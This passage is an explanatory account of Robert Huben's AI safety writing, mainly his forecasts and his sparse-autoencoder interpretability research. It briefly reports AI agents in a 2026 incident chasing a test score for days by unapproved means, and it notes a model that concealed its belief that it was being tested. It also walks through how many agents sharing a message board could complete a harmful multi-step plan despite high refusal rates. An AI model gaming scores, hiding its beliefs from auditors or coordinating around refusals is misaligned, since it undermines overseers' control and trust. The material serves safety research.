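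A shared message board can also make Huben's 100-step plan much more likely to succeed. One agent that takes each step only 1% of the time will almost never finish. If 700 such agents share the plan, decide independently, and need only one volunteer per step, the chance that at least one volunteers for a given step is 1 − 0.99^700, or 99.9%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps is about 92%. Real agents do not decide independently, and some might warn the operator, but a refusal rate that makes a single agent safe may still provide almost no protection in a large group.

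### Forecasts and stated beliefs

Huben opened his November 2023 retrospective by calling the AI safety landscape "totally transformed" since the blog began. In March 2023, he published nine forecasts about AI products, and he graded them that December in *Rating my AI Predictions*.

| Forecast | Probability | Result in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT can generate images by the end of 2023 | 70% | True |
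| OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft announce nothing about video in production-ready language models in 2023 | 90% | True by Huben's count |
| Every public model that accepts audio first turns it into text | 90% | False |
| Every public model that accepts images processes the image itself, not a caption | 70% | True |
| At least one public model uses a "Quick Query" tool (Bing Chat would count) | 95% | True |
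| ChatGPT uses such a tool | 70% | True |
| More than 12 months pass between the first model that uses tools and one allowed to write and run code arbitrarily | 70% | Open |
| More than 24 months pass between them | 50% | Open |
| No public product is designed to spend a user's money, for example by buying an egg whisk | 90% | True |

Huben's only clearly wrong forecast was about audio. He had written "all" while thinking "most", so Google's Gemini alone was enough to falsify it. A commenter had expected Gemini to handle audio because Google had been working on such models for more than 18 months.

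Huben's seven resolved forecasts have a Brier score of 0.1575. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would give 0.25. The audio forecast accounts for almost three quarters of the total squared error.

Huben also concluded that he had otherwise been too cautious, since all his other resolved forecasts came true. There is little evidence for this, because his seven probabilities add up to 5.75 expected successes and he had six. All three of his 70% forecasts came true, but that would happen about a third of the time even if 70% was exactly right.

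The grade depends more on the video forecast. Huben did not count Gemini against this forecast, because Google had confirmed that it made the promotional video with still images and text prompts. However, the forecast covered any paper or press release, and Google's announcement presented Gemini as a model that could understand video. Huben's reading has some support, since he had specified "production-ready" models. If he had counted Gemini as a miss, his score would have been 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

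A commenter who had worked at the search company You.com disputed the code forecast, pointing out that You.com and OpenAI already let models run code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Huben, replying as Robert_AIZI, said the word "arbitrarily" had saved him but admitted he had not thought of this middle ground. The same commenter supported the forecast about purchases, saying that an AI company had considered building such a product and quickly decided that current models were too unreliable.

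In other posts, Huben stated his confidence less precisely. In *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, from April 2023, he suggested that warnings of AI catastrophe speed up AI development, which in turn spreads the warnings. Part of his evidence was Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent source of such warnings, had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI). Huben was confident that his facts supported the claim, but less sure that they were enough to make it true or useful. He called his April 2024 post *The Hidden Scratchpad* a "short, off-the-cuff post to build intuition".

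In late March 2023, he had also assigned at least 90% probability to three conjectures: that language models will be central to the first AGI, that their abilities and safety depend heavily on how people prompt and run them, and that they do not behave like expected utility maximizers, which always take the action that best serves their goal on average, whatever the side effects. Huben wrote that a language model asked for paperclips is more likely to say that it has ordered some from Amazon than that it has turned the universe into paperclips. He worried, though, that a fairly small amount of further training might change this. The agents in the 2026 incident pursued a test score for days by means that nobody had approved. That is closer to what Huben feared than to ordering paperclips from Amazon, though the agents were not necessarily maximizers in the strict sense.

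## Sparse autoencoders: from helping to develop them to testing what they miss, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Huben worked with a group developing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features in a model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a text. His doubts about tools for looking inside a model came from this work.

Researchers need sparse autoencoders because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so the extra features must overlap, and reading one of them picks up a little of the others. This does little harm as long as only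 a few features are active at a time.

Suppose three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If at most two are active, and only in positive amounts, the resulting point determines which ones they are and how strong each is. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, giving the same point as if none were active.

### How an SAE works

Nobody knows a real model's feature directions in advance, so the SAE has to learn them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a network with a single hidden layer, wider than the activation vector x. It computes

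c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc.

Each row of the matrix M is a learned feature, b is a list of learned constants, and c records how active each feature is. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its entry in c. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …).

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum is a sparsity penalty, which encourages the network to use few features. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every row of M, because the network could otherwise have reduced the penalty by lengthening the rows and shrinking c.

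This training needs no labels. A linear probe, by contrast, is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read a chosen property from a model's activations. Unlike a probe, an SAE may find features that nobody thought to look for, but its user cannot make it find a particular one.

### Huben's part in the 2023 work

In June 2023 Huben published a simpler explanation of an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They had tested SAEs on artificial data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and had recovered the features well. Results on a small language model were poorer. One rough estimate was 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. Huben found this ratio alarming because it might make the method hard to scale.

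His own contribution that month, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, tested whether SAEs of different sizes find the same features. For each feature in a smaller SAE, Huben found the highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) with any feature in a larger SAE. The scores clustered near 1 and near 0.3. Random vectors gave almost exactly the same distribution as the lower cluster. This is about what one would expect, since the best match among 8,192 random directions in 128 dimensions has a similarity of roughly 0.33. More than 90% of the features in the smallest SAE recurred, but less than 25% of those in an SAE with 4,096 features did. Huben could not tell whether the rest were dead, were fitting noise, or were real features that the larger SAE had missed.

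In the September paper, Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from example texts and then predict, from the description alone, where the feature would be active in other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. SAE features scored better on average than single coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, although the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Some features also had sensible effects on the output. For example, removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the probability the model assigned to a following "s".

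The paper is cited under two names because the conference version is listed as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Huben wrote that he had not worked on the training side of the project.

A few weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which described very similar work on a one-layer transformer. Huben listed the differences in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*. Anthropic trained its SAE on 8 billion tokens, against 10 million for Huben's team, and revived dead features during training. It also used separate matrices for detecting features and for rebuilding the vector ("untied" weights), whereas Huben's team used M for both. Huben regarded the overlap as a form of replication. A commenter concluded more gloomily that no single team was critical any more and that slowing this research would require stopping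 all of them.

### A board game with a known answer

Both teams had shown that SAEs find interpretable features, but they couldn't tell how many features the SAEs missed, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a model trained on ordinary text. In March 2024 Huben looked for a case where at least some of the features were known, and chose the board game Othello.

Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the player's color, so a square can change state many times. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves alone. Neel Nanda and others later showed that its activations encode the whole board linearly. The model predicts both players' moves, and the encoding is clearest when each square is classified as empty, the current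 player's or the opponent's. That gives 64 × 3 = 192 features that Huben could name beforehand, which he called "called-shot" features.

Huben trained his own OthelloGPT, with 25 million parameters and eight layers, on 640,000 random games. He trained a linear probe for each square on the residual stream at layer 6. To compare probes with SAE features, he used AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Of the 192 probe directions, 180 scored above 0.9. The other 12 belonged to the four central squares, which are filled when the game begins.

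An SAE with 1,024 features, trained on the same layer, had only 9 features above 0.9. All 9 detected whether a square was empty. This is the easiest property to compute, because a square outside the center is filled exactly when its move appears in the list. The best feature for detecting who owned a disc reached 0.86, and it was for a corner square, where discs can never change color. Huben trained the SAE ten times from different random starts, and features for the corners and the squares around the center kept appearing.

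Some of the other features were interpretable in ways Huben had not named in advance. One was strongly active when the five squares F2 to F6 were all white, and weakly active when the neighboring squares E2 to E6 were. Huben found the weaker activation astonishing. He said he could not analyze most of the features, because Othello positions are much harder for a person to read than English.

After publication, Huben followed commenters' suggestions to try earlier layers and untied weights. Layer 3 produced up to 30 good classifiers, and untied weights improved the result slightly, so he raised his reported figure to 33 of 180, or 18%. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the total of 180 comes from probes on layer 6, and a commenter reported that probes are less accurate in earlier layers.

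### How much the OthelloGPT test proves

Huben's model was weaker than the original OthelloGPT. It predicted an illegal move 5% of the time, against 0.01% for the original, and his probes misjudged 10% of squares, compared with 0.5% in earlier work. His results might therefore have reflected a model that represented the board poorly. That explanation became much less likely when Andy Arditi, from a group of researchers mentored by Nanda, reported on the same page that the group had trained SAEs of several sizes on the original model at layer 6 and found "extremely similar results". After Huben's post, they saw little need to write up their own results.

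The SAE may have been undertrained. One commenter inferred this from Huben's plot of reconstruction error against the number of active features, and thought 10 or 100 times more data would be reasonable. Huben planned to use more data. He also acknowledged that he had never checked how well OthelloGPT would play if the SAE's reconstruction replaced its real activations, so nobody knows how much of the information the model uses was lost in the reconstruction.

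A more basic disagreement was whether the SAE ought to find single squares at all. One commenter wrote, "You don't get to pick the ontology", meaning that the model and the training method determine which concepts come out. Another suggested that an SAE might represent long runs of one color more efficiently as runs. The sparsity penalty does favor this. If five squares have perpendicular features of length 1, each active at strength 1, representing them separately gives a penalty proportional to 5. A single feature pointing along their sum can rebuild the same vector at strength √5, for a penalty proportional to about 2.24. An SAE will therefore tend to learn the run if those five squares often occur together in its training data, which would fit Huben's F2 to F6 feature.

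Huben's measure could also miss information that the SAE had preserved. Suppose three features are each active on a different third of the boards where a square is empty, and on no other boards. Each has an AUROC of only 0.67, although together they classify the square perfectly. A commenter proposed testing for this with probes that use a few SAE features at a time. Huben thought the failure was plausible and hoped somebody would run the test.

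Huben accepted that researchers can't choose the ontology, and said this was what interested him. An advanced AI might contain one set of concepts that people understand and another that is alien to them. An SAE could then produce many interpretable features and still miss the human concepts. Huben wanted to show by example that this is possible. One model is enough for that, but not for estimating how often it happens in language models. He reworded his boldest claims after a commenter found them jarring, and said he did not want anyone to give up on SAEs.

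### Features in a commercial model

Two months later, Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that SAEs also work on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Huben estimated that even the smallest had at least 30 features per dimension of the residual stream, whereas his own team had mostly used two. He welcomed the result in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* (June 2024) but thought it did not address his main worry.

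One of Huben's criticisms was about the names given to features. Anthropic had found a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and a version of Claude with that feature forced to ten times its normal maximum was briefly famous. Huben estimated from Anthropic's graph that less than 10% of the feature's activations were strong enough to be about the bridge. Anthropic itself had scored text at the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. This mismatch matters little for steering a model by turning a feature up, but it matters a great deal for shutting a model down whenever a "code error" feature becomes active, because most alarms would be false. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

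A co-author of the 2023 paper replied that strong activations affect the model's output more than weak ones, so a fair measure should weight activations by size. The co-author still shared part of the concern, because weak activations also have some effect and a dangerous behavior could depend on several of them at once.

Huben then checked whether the smaller SAE's features also appeared in the larger one. Using Anthropic's published lists of safety-relevant features, he looked for counterparts to 22 features from the 1-million-feature SAE in the list for the 34-million-feature one, and found 7. "Villainous plots to take over the world" had a fairly close match in expressions of a desire to seize power, but features for betrayal and for enriching nuclear material had none. Huben concluded that even if one feature in Claude would solve alignment, finding it might depend on the random seed.

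The lists are not enough to support that conclusion. A commenter pointed out that they were probably not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that searching the full SAE would turn up counterparts for at least some of the missing 15. Huben thought this plausible, but wondered how Anthropic had picked such neatly matching pairs if it had not searched for them. The seven matches out of 22 are at best a lower limit on how many features recur. Comparing the feature directions, as Huben had done in 2023, would have been a much better test, but only Anthropic had the weights.

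He was also puzzled by a statistic that Anthropic took to mean that SAE features are not simply neurons. Anthropic wrote that for 82% of the features it sampled, the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature. Huben considered 0.3 enormous. When he simulated unrelated signals, the highest correlation did not reach 0.02. That fits what chance would produce, since with 100,000 samples a chance correlation is typically about 0.003, and the largest of 240,000 should be around 0.015.

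But unrelated signals are an unrealistic comparison, because features and neurons respond to the same text and share many ordinary causes. A correlation of 0.3 also means that the neuron accounts for only 9% of the feature's variation, and Anthropic inspected such pairs and found almost no resemblance in meaning. The remaining 18% of features, which each had a neuron with a correlation above 0.3, may be more interesting.

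In late 2024, Huben again tested SAEs on data with known answers, this time using them to sort points in a plane into clusters. He still worried that the interpretability of SAEs might be an illusion, which data with visible answers could help to expose. He described each point by its closeness to 100 fixed reference points and allowed only one feature to be active at a time. On two of the four artificial datasets, the features typically matched the true clusters almost perfectly. On a grid of 18 clusters they did so only after further adjustments, and on the remaining dataset the SAE drew boundaries in the wrong places. Huben had supplied the number of clusters in advance, and his method for inferring it worked on only one dataset. He had not compared the results with standard clustering methods.

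### What later research found

Later work has mostly supported Huben's central doubt. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained many SAEs on Othello and chess models and measured how well the features together reconstructed the board, which allowed for a square's state being spread over several features. The SAEs recovered much of the board, but less than linear probes did.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues extended the comparison to language models in 2025, using 113 classification tasks. They included conditions that ought to favor SAEs, such as very few labelled examples or many wrong labels. SAEs sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Kenny Peng and colleagues have since argued in a position paper that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This distinction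 is sensible, but Huben's problem remains, because someone looking for unknown dangers still needs to know what share of them an SAE is likely to miss, and that share can only be estimated using known features.

Other researchers have questioned whether SAEs are needed to untangle neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE features do. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job,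 counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts. Huben made the same complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If neurons are this orderly, it is less surprising that some SAE features resemble them.

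Neurons do not solve the called-shot problem either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had similarly done worse than probes on Othello boards.

The large laboratories have also become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, toward work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so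 reading their text reveals less.

SAEs remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still calls them "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant. But Anthropic has also developed a method that replaces the list of features with ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. As with an SAE, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description can still omit the property a safety researcher is looking for.
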